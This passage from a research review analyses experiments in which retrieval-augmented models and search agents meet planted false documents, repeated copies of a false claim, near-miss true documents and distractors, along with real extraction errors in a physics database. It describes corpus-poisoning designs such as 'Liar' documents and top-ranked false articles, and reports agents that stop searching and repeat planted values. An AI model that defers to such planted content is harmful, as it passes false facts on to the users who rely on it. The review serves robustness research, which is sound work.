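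False answers were most common when the edited sentence came at the end of its passage. On TriviaQA with the documents-first instruction, the average misleading rate was 37.0% at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. In a separate check with 300 questions for each of two models, moving the sentence from the middle to the end raised the rate by about 10 points under the same instruction. The check showed no statistically clear difference between the beginning and the middle, or between any positions under the own-knowledge instruction.

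### Did search training make models easier to mislead?

The search-trained agents had the highest misleading rates on every question set. Their developers had taught them to search before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This training could plausibly teach a model to trust whatever it retrieves, if the rewarded answers usually come from retrieved text, but Zhou and colleagues point out that their comparison does not isolate the effect of search training.

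The models' misleading rates are hard to compare because each covers a different set of questions. On the English medical exams, GPT-5.6 answered 912 of 1,000 questions correctly without documents, while Search-R1, one of the agents, answered 597 correctly. Search-R1 may also have been less sure of the answers it did know. *ClashEval* found that less confident models follow documents more often.

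The small open models make a better comparison, because they knew about as many of the medical answers as the agents did (591 on average, against 633). Under the own-knowledge instruction, their misleading rate was 23%, compared with 40% for the agents. But the two groups may have known different answers, and they also differ in their underlying models and other training. With live search off, the agents were also working outside the conditions they had trained for.

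To test the effect of search training, researchers would need versions of the same model from before and after that training. They could compare the versions on questions that both answer correctly without documents. If the later version gave the planted answer more often, search training would be the likely cause.

### Adding the correct document

In the main tests of *ClashEval* and *RAG-Stress*, the false passage replaced the true one. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, also put true and false documents in the same prompt. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other health matters, such as whether duct tape works on warts. Every question asks whether a treatment helps, so the documents conflict over a yes-or-no answer rather than a number.

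Human assessors had already labelled documents for each question. Helpful documents were credible and agreed with the medical consensus, while harmful ones contradicted it. The researchers added adversarial documents, which a language model had written to mislead. Some of these reworded a harmful document, and others reversed the facts in a helpful one. For the most effective type, called "Liar", the model wrote a document from scratch that argued for the wrong answer.

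They first gave each model one document at a time. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 answered correctly when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document in the prompt | COVID-19 questions | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 89% |
| Helpful | 95% | 98% |
| Harmful | 70% | 38% |
| Helpful document with its facts reversed | 79% | 35% |
| Liar | 19% | 4% |

Five other models, including GPT-5, showed the same general pattern. The researchers suggest that models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better because developers had given that subject more attention during training.

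Amirshahi and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 one helpful and one misleading document together. When the non-COVID questions were worded to lean towards the correct answer, the model's accuracy was 1.7% with a Liar document alone. Adding a helpful document raised accuracy to 39.1% if it came first and 45.0% if it came second. They conclude that helpful evidence can protect a model from misleading documents.

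The protection was far from complete, though. GPT-4.1 had scored 97.4% on these questions with only a helpful document and 92.5% with no documents. With both documents, it did much worse than with none, and slightly worse than the 50% it could expect from picking one document at random and repeating its answer. The design didn't ensure that the helpful document refuted the Liar document, so the model may have seen two confident articles and no decisive evidence for either. Even so, answering from memory would usually have given the correct answer.

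GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when given eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, but it answered only 4% of the non-COVID questions correctly when given eight Liar passages and two helpful ones. The researchers put the larger group first in both cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how many passages of each kind there were from the effect of their order.

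In another test, a reranker chose the ten passages from all the available documents. About 94% of its choices for the non-COVID questions were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of those questions correctly. The researchers blame retrieval for the result, but they had supplied six adversarial documents for every helpful one, and adversarial documents made up about 77% of the collection before reranking.

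The user's wording also affected accuracy. With no documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the non-COVID questions correctly when the wording leaned towards the correct answer, but only 66.7% when it leaned towards the wrong one. Adding a helpful document raised the 66.7% to 93.0%.

All these results are based on few questions. The published error margins are calculated as if each response were independent, but hundreds of responses come from the same 27 questions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

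### Repetition, order and the number of sources

If several pages copy the false torque summary, a search may return 28 Nm five times and 24 Nm once. The five copies are no better evidence than one, because they all repeat the same mistake. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether language models take this into account. It used 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with an average of nine web passages per question.

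Naphade first recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied passages that all supported the opposite answer. The passages came from different sources in one condition and were paraphrases of a single passage in the other. The table shows how often the model changed its answer within ten passages, on a sample of 200 questions.

| Model | Different sources | Paraphrases of one source |
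|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often in response to paraphrases than to passages from different sources. With only one or two passages, Llama-3.1-70B was swayed more by different sources, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate repeated statements as more truthful.

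Other differences between the two conditions could explain part of the gap. The average question had fewer than five passages on each side, so the models may have seen more paraphrases than independent passages. The passages may also have differed in quality. Automated judges rated three-quarters of the web passages as weak evidence, and one printed example, a passage against the diamond industry, is just a bibliography entry. A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than many of the web passages.

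Repetition had less effect when Naphade started with one passage for each answer and then added more passages for one of them. Models changed their answers less often and needed more evidence to do so. Different sources now influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases still had more influence in some tests with smaller models. Having some correct evidence beside the false summary may therefore weaken the effect of further copies without removing it.

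The questions have no agreed answers, so Naphade could count how often a model changed its answer but not how often it was wrong. A model that changes its answer after reading ten good passages may be right to do so. Showing that repetition causes errors would require the same experiment on questions with known answers, such as the bolt's torque.

The models reported a conflict between the passages in about 90% of cases or more, but they were poor at identifying which evidence had influenced them. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would most affect its decision, it named the right one for only 26% of 200 questions.

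Order had a smaller and less consistent effect than content. With one passage on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the passage supporting that answer came first. In the health study, GPT-4.1 did slightly better when the helpful document came second, although the error margins mostly overlapped. In *RAG-Stress*, the false claim was most effective at the end of a passage. The results differ on whether the first or last position is stronger. However, the first two studies varied the order of whole documents, while *RAG-Stress* varied the position of a sentence within a document. None of the three supports a general rule about where to put the most reliable source.

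### Similar and unrelated distractors

Some distractors do not contradict the evidence the way a false value does. Two studies of long conversations and changing records tested such distractors, and their results seem to conflict on which kind of distractor does more harm.

*UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026) tested whether models could use information from a user's past conversations to write long answers, such as plans and summaries. In one experiment, the prompt contained all the relevant conversations and 0 to 40 others, which served as similar or unrelated distractors. Similar distractors shared vocabulary with the relevant conversations but were about something else. Unrelated distractors came from different subject areas, such as fitness conversations added to a question about personal finance.

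Language-model judges compared each answer with a reference answer written from the relevant conversations alone. A score of 100 meant that the new answer was as good as the reference. Ten similar distractors lowered the scores of three Qwen3 models to between 48 and 63, while ten unrelated ones lowered them to between about 67 and 71. Two or three similar distractors removed a quarter of the score, and most of the drop came from the first ten. With 40 distractors, the effects of the two kinds were closer to equal, especially for the two larger models.

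The early drop may be somewhat exaggerated. The score for zero distractors came from a light paraphrase of the reference answer, whereas every other score came from an answer the model wrote from scratch. A new answer could therefore lose points for changes in emphasis or organisation, even if the distractors had not confused the model. This would lower the scores for both kinds of distractor, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

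In *MINTEVAL*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) took very simple stories that track changing facts, such as where someone is, and inserted one, three or five distractor sentences between the facts. Some distractors had the same short, simple form as the facts, and others came from novels. When a RAG system searched the text for evidence, the sentences from novels lowered its accuracy more, because the search retrieved them more often. When the model read the whole text, the kind of distractor made little difference to accuracy.

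The difference between the two designs explains much of the conflict. Qing and colleagues kept all the relevant evidence in the prompt, so distractors could interfere only with how the model read it. In the RAG test by Lee and colleagues, distractors could also displace the evidence from the search results. The larger effect of unrelated sentences, which is an effect on retrieval, appeared only in that test.

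Even when the model read everything, similar distractors did more harm than dissimilar ones in *UTILMEM*, while similarity hardly mattered in *MINTEVAL*. But "similar" meant different things in the two studies. In *UTILMEM*, similar distractors were whole conversations that shared many words with the evidence, and the model had to decide what belonged in a long answer. In *MINTEVAL*, they were single sentences with the same structure as the facts, and the answers were short. Lee and colleagues also removed any sentence with the same subject and object as a fact, which excluded the distractors most likely to confuse the model.

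These differences could explain the remaining conflict, but no experiment has tested them. Researchers could do so by using the same two sets of distractors twice, once with the evidence fixed in the prompt and once with a search system choosing what the model reads. It is also unclear why the search favoured sentences from novels, since search systems normally rank similar text higher. The length or richer vocabulary of those sentences may have contributed.

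Lee and colleagues also estimated how many errors come from retrieval and how many from reading. They examined four systems on questions about the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. The text that the systems retrieved or stored in memory contained the necessary evidence in 58.3% of cases. In 25.2% of all cases, the systems had the evidence but failed to answer correctly, or about four in ten of the cases where they had it. Retrieval and storage were the larger problem, since the evidence was missing in 41.7% of cases.

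Neither study added a false value for the quantity in question. Their results show that distractors can make a model overlook or misuse evidence, but not how a model would choose between 24 and 28 Nm for the same bolt.

### What the agent might have done next

A model that receives only the false summary cannot look for the manual, whereas an agent with a search tool might search again. If the model answers 28 Nm, it may have relied too readily on the summary, or it may have given the only answer the prompt supported. The prompt in *RAG-Stress* also required a single short answer, so the response could not include a request to check another source.

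A model may choose correctly between the manual and the summary when a researcher supplies both, yet never search for the manual when it works alone. Experiments that supply both documents therefore don't test the search, where the agent might fail.

In the stopping model from *DRNOISE*, δ₀ is the chance of a false answer without the refuting evidence, and δ₁ is the chance with it. A test with only the false passage gives a rough estimate of δ₀. A test with both passages gives some information about δ₁, provided that the true passage refutes the false one. Neither test measures r, the chance that the agent finds the refuting evidence before it stops.

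Suppose a model gives the false torque 90% of the time when it has seen only the summary and 20% of the time when it has also seen the manual. If it finds the manual in 90% of its searches, it will give the false torque 27% of the time. If it finds the manual in only 30%, it will do so 69% of the time, even though it reads and chooses equally well in both cases.

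## Experiments in which agents search a corpus containing false documents

When an agent runs its own searches, a false document can compete with the correct one in the prompt and also change what the agent searches for next and when it stops. *DRNOISE*, published in July 2026, captures these effects with paired tests. Other experiments put a false article at the top of the search results, repeat one false claim on many pages, or add true documents that answer a slightly different question.

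### One false summary among scattered records

*DRNOISE* has 100 tasks, ten for each of ten kinds of reasoning, including matching records across tables, ranking candidates, adding up costs and finding the latest date that meets a condition. The researchers wrote the tasks and documents by hand. Each task has 16 or 17 truthful records on average, divided between two routes to the correct answer.

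In the supplier task, one route starts from a procurement directory that lists Brindle Components (the correct answer) as V-73, Orison Fabrication as V-18 and Tern Alloy as V-44. The agent uses these codes to connect the certification and shipping records to each firm. The other route starts from the accounts department, where the same firms appear as AC-204, AC-771 and AC-309, and continues through payment and gate records.

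The false summary, which names Orison, is an article in a trade publication called ProcurementPulse. It gives no certificate dates or arrival times, but it repeats nearly all the terms of the question, so a search that uses the question as its query is likely to return it.

The agents could only search. Each search returned excerpts from five documents, and an agent could take up to 100 steps before answering.

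### Results for five models

The table gives averages over three runs, with conditional deference in the last column.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Drop in points | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
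| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B had the smallest drop in accuracy because it solved only 13 tasks on the clean corpus, and it still lost more than half of that score. Its deference rate comes from about 13 tasks per run, which were probably among the easiest, so the rate doesn't show that Qwen3-32B resists false claims better than GPT-5.4.

Accuracy on the clean corpus did not predict robustness well among the other four models. MiMo and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same number of tasks on the clean corpus, but on the noisy corpus GPT-5.4 solved about 16 tasks and MiMo solved only one.

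The researchers used a single GPT-5.4 run as the baseline for their later tests. In that run, the agent solved 81 tasks on the clean corpus. With the false summary added, it gave the false value on 68 of these, stayed correct on 12 and failed in another way on one. It also gave the false value on all 19 tasks that it had not solved on the clean corpus. Ten of those 19 asked for a total cost, and GPT-5.4 could not work out any of the totals from the ledgers.

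The result is no weaker without the ten yes/no tasks, which can inflate deference. GPT-5.4 gave the false value on at least 62 (87%) of the other 71 tasks it had solved.

The false documents disrupted some kinds of task less than others. In one run, Gemini still solved seven of ten ranking tasks and seven of ten tasks that required a site to meet several criteria. It solved none of the 30 tasks that asked for a code name, a set of items or a total cost, though it had solved 29 of them on the clean corpus. There were only ten tasks of each kind, so small differences between kinds mean little.

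The drop also appeared with different agent software. GPT-5.4 running in a framework called MiroFlow fell from 70% to 22%. MiroFlow used a different search budget and the researchers ran it only once, so the comparison doesn't show which framework is more robust.

### What the agent had retrieved before it answered

In the baseline run, every noisy search session retrieved the false summary and at least one truthful record. But the agent searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved every record on one of the two routes in only 16 tasks, down from 45.

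These figures suggest that many failures were acquisition failures, in which the agent stopped too soon. They don't prove it, because the agent could answer correctly without completing a route. On the clean corpus, it solved 81 tasks but completed a route in only 45, so it solved at least 36 without completing one. In those cases, it may have combined records from both routes or guessed.

The agent switched to the false value in 68 tasks. In ten of these, it had retrieved a complete route, so these ten are the most likely to be failures to use retrieved evidence.

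The researchers read what the searches had returned for three tasks, which they chose to illustrate different situations:

- One task asks for a code name. The agent searched twice and got the same five documents each time: the false summary and four records. Nothing in the records ruled out either "Blue Heron", the correct answer, or "Silver Larch", the false one. It stopped there and answered Silver Larch. On the clean corpus, it had searched four times and answered correctly.
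- Another task asks which branch met several conditions in June, including having its battery online. The agent retrieved a register showing that the battery at Brookmere, the false answer, was under maintenance that month. It answered Brookmere anyway.
- The last is another supplier task. By the seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings met every condition and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late arrival again. The agent answered Rook.

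The code-name task shows an acquisition failure, and the other two show use failures. In the Rook case the agent searched nine times, compared with five on the clean corpus, so more searching alone would not have prevented the error. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common each kind of failure is.

### Changing the source, the instructions and the evidence

The researchers then changed one part of the noisy condition at a time, using GPT-5.4 and one run per change. The last column covers the 81 tasks that the baseline run had solved on the clean corpus.

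| Change | Correct out of 100 | False value, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 68 (84%) |
| False claim appears in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 44 (54%) |
| False claim appears in an official audit report | 12 | 67 (83%) |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 56 (69%) |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 16 (20%) |
| Instruction to cite at least two records | 64 | 17 (21%) |
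| A direct true report replaces one route | 63 | 29 (36%) |

The agent was less likely to repeat the claim when it appeared in a forum post instead of the trade publication. The claim was also hedged in the forum post, so the wording may matter as much as the source. An audit report was no more persuasive than the trade publication. Searches returned each version in at least 94 of the 100 runs, so differences in retrieval cannot explain much of the variation in how often the agent repeated the claim.

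Replacing embedding search with BM25 cut accuracy on the clean corpus from 81% to 23%. When the false summary was added, the agent gave the false value on all 23 tasks it had solved without it. The problem therefore also occurs with BM25. The result doesn't show that BM25 makes agents more likely to accept false information, because these 23 tasks are different from, and probably easier than, the 81 solved with embeddings.

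The general instruction told the agent to confirm that its documents supported the answer and to keep searching after the first plausible one. It helped on 16 tasks. The two more specific instructions helped far more, showing that GPT-5.4 could solve most of the tasks with the same search tool and the same false document. But both warned the agent about summaries that state an answer directly, and the only such document written for each task was the false one. *DRNOISE* therefore treats them as a test of what the agent can do, not as a defence that would work elsewhere. Both also told the agent to look for records and to prefer them, so the results can't show whether the agent had been failing to find evidence or failing to use it.

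The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 all the records for each task, so it did not have to search. It answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false summary and 91 with it, giving the false value on eight of the other nine. When the agent had to search, the same document had lowered its score by 69 points. Of the 68 tasks on which the searching agent had switched to the false value, GPT-5.4 answered at least 59 correctly when it was given all the records and the false summary.

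The search records suggest that some failures in the search condition were not simply acquisition failures. The agent completed a route in 16 noisy runs and still gave the false value in at least ten of them (63%), compared with 8% when it received all the records at once. Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate, but the gap is wide. GPT-5.4 seems to use evidence less well when it arrives in excerpts over several searches, mixed with unrelated documents, than when it arrives all together and in full. A test with supplied passages may therefore underestimate how often a searching agent will ignore evidence it has found.

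### Does the design favour the false answer?

In every *DRNOISE* task, the correct answer is scattered across records, and the summary that states an answer in one sentence is wrong. Outside the benchmark, a document that answers a question directly is often right, and trusting it may be sensible. GPT-5.4 reached the correct answer from the records alone about 82% of the time, so an agent that simply repeated an archive's summaries would do better if fewer than 18% of them were wrong.

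The direct true report in the table removes part of this imbalance. The researchers replaced one route with a news brief, analyst's note or similar report that stated the correct answer, and left the other route in place. Accuracy rose from 12% to 63%, so much of the original drop came from the difference in directness. But an agent that saw both reports and picked one at random would be right half the time, and the 95% interval around 63% runs from about 54% to 72%. The agent still gave the false value on 36% of the tasks it had originally solved, even though the remaining records could have shown which report was correct.

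This version is also closest to the mechanic's situation, because the revision C manual states 24 Nm as plainly as the false summary states 28 Nm. The drops of 66 to 88 points apply to questions whose answers someone has to piece together, so 36% is a better guide when a reliable document states the answer outright, although that figure comes from one run of one model.

The imbalance also cannot explain the Brookmere and Rook cases, in which the agent had already retrieved a record that contradicted its answer.

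### A false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) controlled where the false document appeared. They had GPT-5 generate four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and wrote 587 questions about invented laws, companies and events. They removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Agents could run searches, which returned ten results each, and open any article in full. Shah and Ozgur warned the agents that some articles might be false and told them to compare sources.

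In the test condition, the first search returned a false article as the top result. The rest of the corpus stayed the same. Each model attempted every question ten times in both conditions.

| Model | Without the false article | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

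As with Qwen3-32B, the two smallest models had almost no accuracy to lose.

One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law on autonomous agents. Four articles on different sites give it as $2.5 million per violation. The false article gives the penalty as $8.7 million, cites a study that does not exist and calls the lower figure a common error. In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read that article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and gave the same wrong figure.

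In this example, the documents state the truth as directly as the falsehood and in more places, so accuracy can drop sharply without the imbalance in *DRNOISE*. It is unclear how typical this example is, because the paper also says that no single document contains the complete answer to a question. The headline results give overall accuracy and don't separate answers that repeated the false claim from other errors.

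The false article did not shorten the searches. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without it and 6.61 with it, whereas GPT-5.4 in *DRNOISE* went from 7.1 searches to 4.5. These counts measure different things, because Shah and Ozgur's tool calls include opening articles. The tasks also differ. In the supplier task, an agent without the summary has to keep searching to get any answer, so the summary saves it a lot of work. A false article saves less work when several other articles already state the penalty. No experiment has tested whether this explains the difference, but a false document can evidently do harm without making the agent stop early.

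Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents treat first place in a ranking as a sign of reliability. They did not test the first-ranked article at a lower rank, so its content, rather than its rank, could explain the results.

As a test of whether the questions were solvable, people answered 50 questions from one world using the same search tool. They scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The paper doesn't explain the 93%, which would be 46.5 correct answers out of 50. Participants may also have answered some questions correctly with the false article present because they had already seen those questions without it. Even so, the false article probably didn't make the questions unanswerable.

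### Many copies of one false claim

An error in a real archive may spread to many documents. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added one, three or eight paraphrases of a false claim to a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages, which still included the passage with the correct answer. Each of their 1,114 questions requires at least two facts, so an agent usually has to identify an intermediate person or place before it can find the correct passage. Agents could search up to four times, and each search returned three passages.

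One copy of the false claim changed between 29% and 48% of the answers that agents had got right on the clean corpus. Eight copies changed between 58% and 73%, depending on the agent. Model size made little difference. With eight copies, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters gave the false answer on 63% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and one with 7 billion did so on 61%.

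The researchers then divided those questions by whether the agent had retrieved the passage with the correct answer. These are the figures for the smaller model:

| Copies of the false claim | Retrieved the correct passage | Gave false answer after retrieving it | Gave false answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 26.3% | 31.4% | 67.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |

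Yang and colleagues conclude that repeating a false document misleads agents mainly by keeping them from seeing the correct passage. Three copies can fill a page of search results, and once the agent had the correct passage, eight copies misled it no more often than one. This is broadly consistent with Naphade's finding that repetition had less influence on models that also had a passage supporting the other side.

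The table only partly supports that conclusion. Its columns combine to give an overall false-answer rate of about 45% with one copy and 62% with eight. If the agent had retrieved the correct passage less often but otherwise behaved as it did with one copy, the rate would have risen by only 4 points. If we instead assume it behaved as it did with eight copies, the same fall in retrieval accounts for 13 of the 17 points. The rest comes from cases where the agent never found the passage, in which it gave the false answer more often as the number of copies rose. The questions on which the agent finds the passage may also be easier, which would lower the false-answer rate in that group.

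For comparison, the researchers also added copies of a true claim, using the same text as the false copies and changing only the answer. Eight true copies raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Search-R1, an agent trained to search, averaged 2.49 searches on the clean corpus, 1.89 with true copies and 1.91 with false ones. It appears to stop searching once it finds a passage that gives an answer, right or wrong.

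The study also compares a model before and after search training, which *RAG-Stress* did not do. With eight copies, Search-R1 gave the false answer on 66% of the questions it had answered correctly, against 61% for the model it was trained from. The researchers also repeated the training twice themselves, and the rates were 63% and 69%. Training that rewards correct answers on a clean corpus seems to make agents slightly easier to mislead. The evidence is not conclusive, because the two versions used different prompts and had answered different questions correctly.

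EchoNet, a related test, covered nine openly available models. According to Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, the models easily spotted a single false page, but surrounding a real source with several pages that repeated the same falsehood lowered average accuracy by 22 points. Fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2 or Qwen3.8. The 22-point drop is hard to compare with the other results because the article omits the number of questions, the number of fake pages, and whether the models could recall the answers from training. Such recall might explain why single false pages did so little damage here and so much in *DRNOISE*.

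### True documents that answer a nearby question

A document without errors can also mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Academy Awards ceremony at which the presenters first announced the wrong film as Best Picture. A page that correctly names the film first announced is a near miss for someone who wants the official winner, as the revision B manual is for the mechanic.

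The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one so that it kept most of its wording but had a different answer. They added documents that stated the rewritten question, its correct answer, and some background. For benchmarks that use the live web, they merged these documents into Google's results for each search, so they did not have to publish them online.

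They tested three models on all four benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average over the 12 combinations. The largest drop was 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%, for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for research tasks, on a benchmark called xbench. It gave the nearby answer 27% of the time there. The model might have given some of those answers anyway, since the answer to a similar question is a natural mistake.

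Averaged over the four benchmarks, Tongyi and GPT-5 mini each lost about 9 points, while Gemini 3 Flash lost almost nothing, partly because it rarely opened the added documents. On 100 xbench questions, both Tongyi and Gemini received excerpts from these documents in every run, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. Gemini's average also includes a gain on BrowseComp-Plus, where its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In at least one case, it used the nearby answer as a clue to the right one.

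An agent can also notice the mismatch and still answer incorrectly. For one question, Tongyi had to find a compound's identification number in PubChem, a chemistry database. An added document gave 325.8, which Tongyi correctly recognised as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and reported the number it found, 160966, instead of the correct 4192. This answer counts towards the accuracy drop, but not towards the rate at which agents gave the nearby answer.

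Such indirect damage may be common. In another test, Tongyi received ten added records per question. Its accuracy was 49.5% when all ten concerned the same nearby question and 73.0% when they concerned several. Tongyi gave the nearby answers 20% of the time in one condition and 15% in the other, so most of the gap came from other wrong answers.

The researchers also varied when the agent saw the document and how it was worded. Tongyi gave the nearby answer 15% of the time when the document appeared late in a search and 9% when it appeared early. A document in question-and-answer form misled it 23% of the time, compared with 19% for ordinary prose. With 100 questions in each condition, both differences could be due to chance. Telling GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in mind reduced how often it gave the nearby answer from 20.7% to 14.3%, but its accuracy with the added documents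 rose by less than 2 percentage points.

The 5.9-point drop is far smaller than the drops in *DRNOISE*, as expected when an agent can reject the added documents from their wording alone. But the two experiments used different models and questions, so the difference between their results does not measure how much more harmful false values are than near misses.

### Five kinds of distractor in a shared corpus

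Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, mixed several kinds of distractor together. Each of their 279 tasks gives an agent a series of past measurements, such as weekly unemployment claims, and asks for evidence that would help to forecast the next values. All the tasks share a corpus of 10,342 documents. A typical task has 12 documents that contain useful evidence, and every task has 25 distractors of the following types:

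- An "irrelevant" document describes the right subject and period but says nothing that would help with the forecast.
- An "off-variable" document explains changes in some other quantity.
- An "off-entity" document describes a similar organisation or place.
- An "off-window" document covers the wrong period.
- A "counterfactual history" document misdescribes the past measurements and predicts the future from that mistake.

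The last type is the closest to a false value, and the agent's own prompt contains the evidence against it. In one task, the numbers in the prompt show that weekly claims repeatedly peaked at about 240,000 to 250,000 with no lasting upward trend. A distractor asserts that each low point has been higher than the one before and predicts that claims will keep breaking above 250,000.

Five agents searched the corpus. Four reported 3% to 4% of the useful evidence, and more than 70% of their citations were to distractors. OpenAI's Codex reported 27.9% of the evidence, but over half of its citations were to distractors. About two-thirds of the corpus consists of distractors, so an agent that cited documents at random would cite distractors about two-thirds of the time. Although the five types of distractor were about equally common in the corpus, agents cited counterfactual histories most. They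 seem to have judged documents by how plausible the account sounded, without checking it against the measurements.

Bad evidence sometimes made the forecasts worse than no evidence. The researchers passed each agent's findings to a separate forecasting system and measured its error. The error for one forecasting system was 0.357 with no documents, 0.228 with the original background information, 0.322 with the findings from Codex, and 0.539 with those from an agent called Bench2Future.

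To find out why, they removed everything from Codex's findings that came from a distractor or lacked support. On a subset of tasks, this closed roughly half the gap between forecasts made with Codex's findings and those made with the complete evidence. The other half remained because Codex had never reported the evidence. Codex had found 50.6% of the useful documents, so part of that loss came from failing to extract the relevant facts from documents it had already retrieved.

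*Dr-CiK* does not run the same tasks on a corpus without distractors, so it can't show how much each type of distractor changes what an agent looks for. The researchers checked that an agent could reject every distractor using its prompt and the document. Automatic rules cleared 6,583 of the 6,975 distractors, a stricter check cleared 386, and people inspected the last six.

### Which models these results cover

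These experiments mostly used models from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and none reports testing the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The newest systems tested on a corpus containing both a false document and evidence refuting it include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models do better. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, GPT-5 and o3 kept a larger share of their original accuracy than GPT-4o did. But in *DRNOISE*, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the second-highest score on the clean corpus and the highest deference rate of the five models.

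*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (August 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5, by planting a false colour for a meaningless code and recording whether the model repeated it. The model had no other evidence about the code, so repeating the planted colour could be a correct response. The experiment therefore didn't measure how the model resolves conflicting evidence.

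## Naturally occurring conflicts and tests of deployed search tools

In most of these experiments, researchers or language models wrote the false documents. How far the results carry over to a real archive depends partly on whether real errors resemble planted ones. Scientific papers offer a way to check this, because someone can consult the paper to find out what a disputed number meant.

### How published values come to disagree

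*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* examines a database of Pockels coefficients, which describe how strongly an electric field changes the way a crystal bends light and are measured in picometres per volt (pm/V). Nobody had compiled the measured values, so the researchers had GPT-4o extract them from 49 papers, along with related properties. Automatic checks accepted 414 of the 816 candidate values it extracted.

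Even the accepted records often seemed to contradict each other. The researchers grouped 232 of them by material, crystal direction, source paper and recorded conditions. When records had to match on every recorded condition, 39% were in groups whose highest value exceeded the lowest by more than 10%. The share was 72% when temperature and strain were the only conditions that had to match. Each group came from a single paper, so these figures don't show how often separate papers contradict each other.

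All the values in such a group may be correct, because the record may omit the condition that explains the difference. For example, Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, notes that the coefficient of barium titanate drops by roughly half when the crystal is cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero. A crystal that is free to deform can also have a coefficient at least twice that of the same crystal held rigid, and papers often leave out the superscript that distinguishes the two.

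Other records were simply wrong. The researchers compared 112 accepted values from three well-known papers with a reference set that people had compiled by hand, and found 30 defective. Seventeen of these contradicted the reference set:

- Eleven had the right number under the wrong crystal direction.
- Two had the right number under the wrong mechanical condition.
- Four were ten times too small because of a mistaken unit.

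The other 13 were faulty regardless of what the reference set contained. Some had labels that the crystal's symmetry rules out. The three papers were dense and one was a scan, so the 27% defect rate is probably higher than it would be for a typical modern paper.

In 13 of the 17 cases, the number itself was genuine, whereas planted false values usually appear nowhere else in the corpus. A planted note would imitate these errors more closely if it copied 22 Nm from the revision B manual and presented it as the torque for revision C. This value could be harder to reject than 28 Nm, because an agent looking for confirmation would find it in a real manual. But a careful agent could use that manual to work out how the mistake arose.

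Some real errors are much cruder. An early version of the database listed cadmium telluride's coefficient as 110 pm/V, although the source paper reported 15.5. The "110" was the name of a direction in the crystal. The results of *ClashEval* suggest that models might reject an error this large more often than a torque of 28 Nm, which is much closer to its correct value.

The checks blocked 86 candidate values because the paper was quoting another source or making a comparison, not reporting its own result. If the database had accepted them, each would have looked like a new measurement, and an error in the original would have seemed better supported every time another paper quoted it. Copies of the false torque summary would add apparent support in much the same way.

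### A worked consistency test

The Birge ratio tests whether several reported values agree as closely as their stated uncertainties imply they should. Suppose three papers give the following values for the same crystal (the numbers are invented):

104 ± 4, 108 ± 4 and 52 ± 2 pm/V

Each value gets a weight of 1 divided by its squared uncertainty. The weights are 1/16, 1/16 and 1/4, so the third value counts four times as much as either of the others. The weighted mean is

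(104 + 108 + 4 × 52) / 6 = 70

The next step divides each value's distance from the mean by its uncertainty, squares the result and adds up the squares:

χ² = (34/4)² + (38/4)² + (18/2)² = 72.25 + 90.25 + 81 = 243.5

With three values, n − 1 is 2, so

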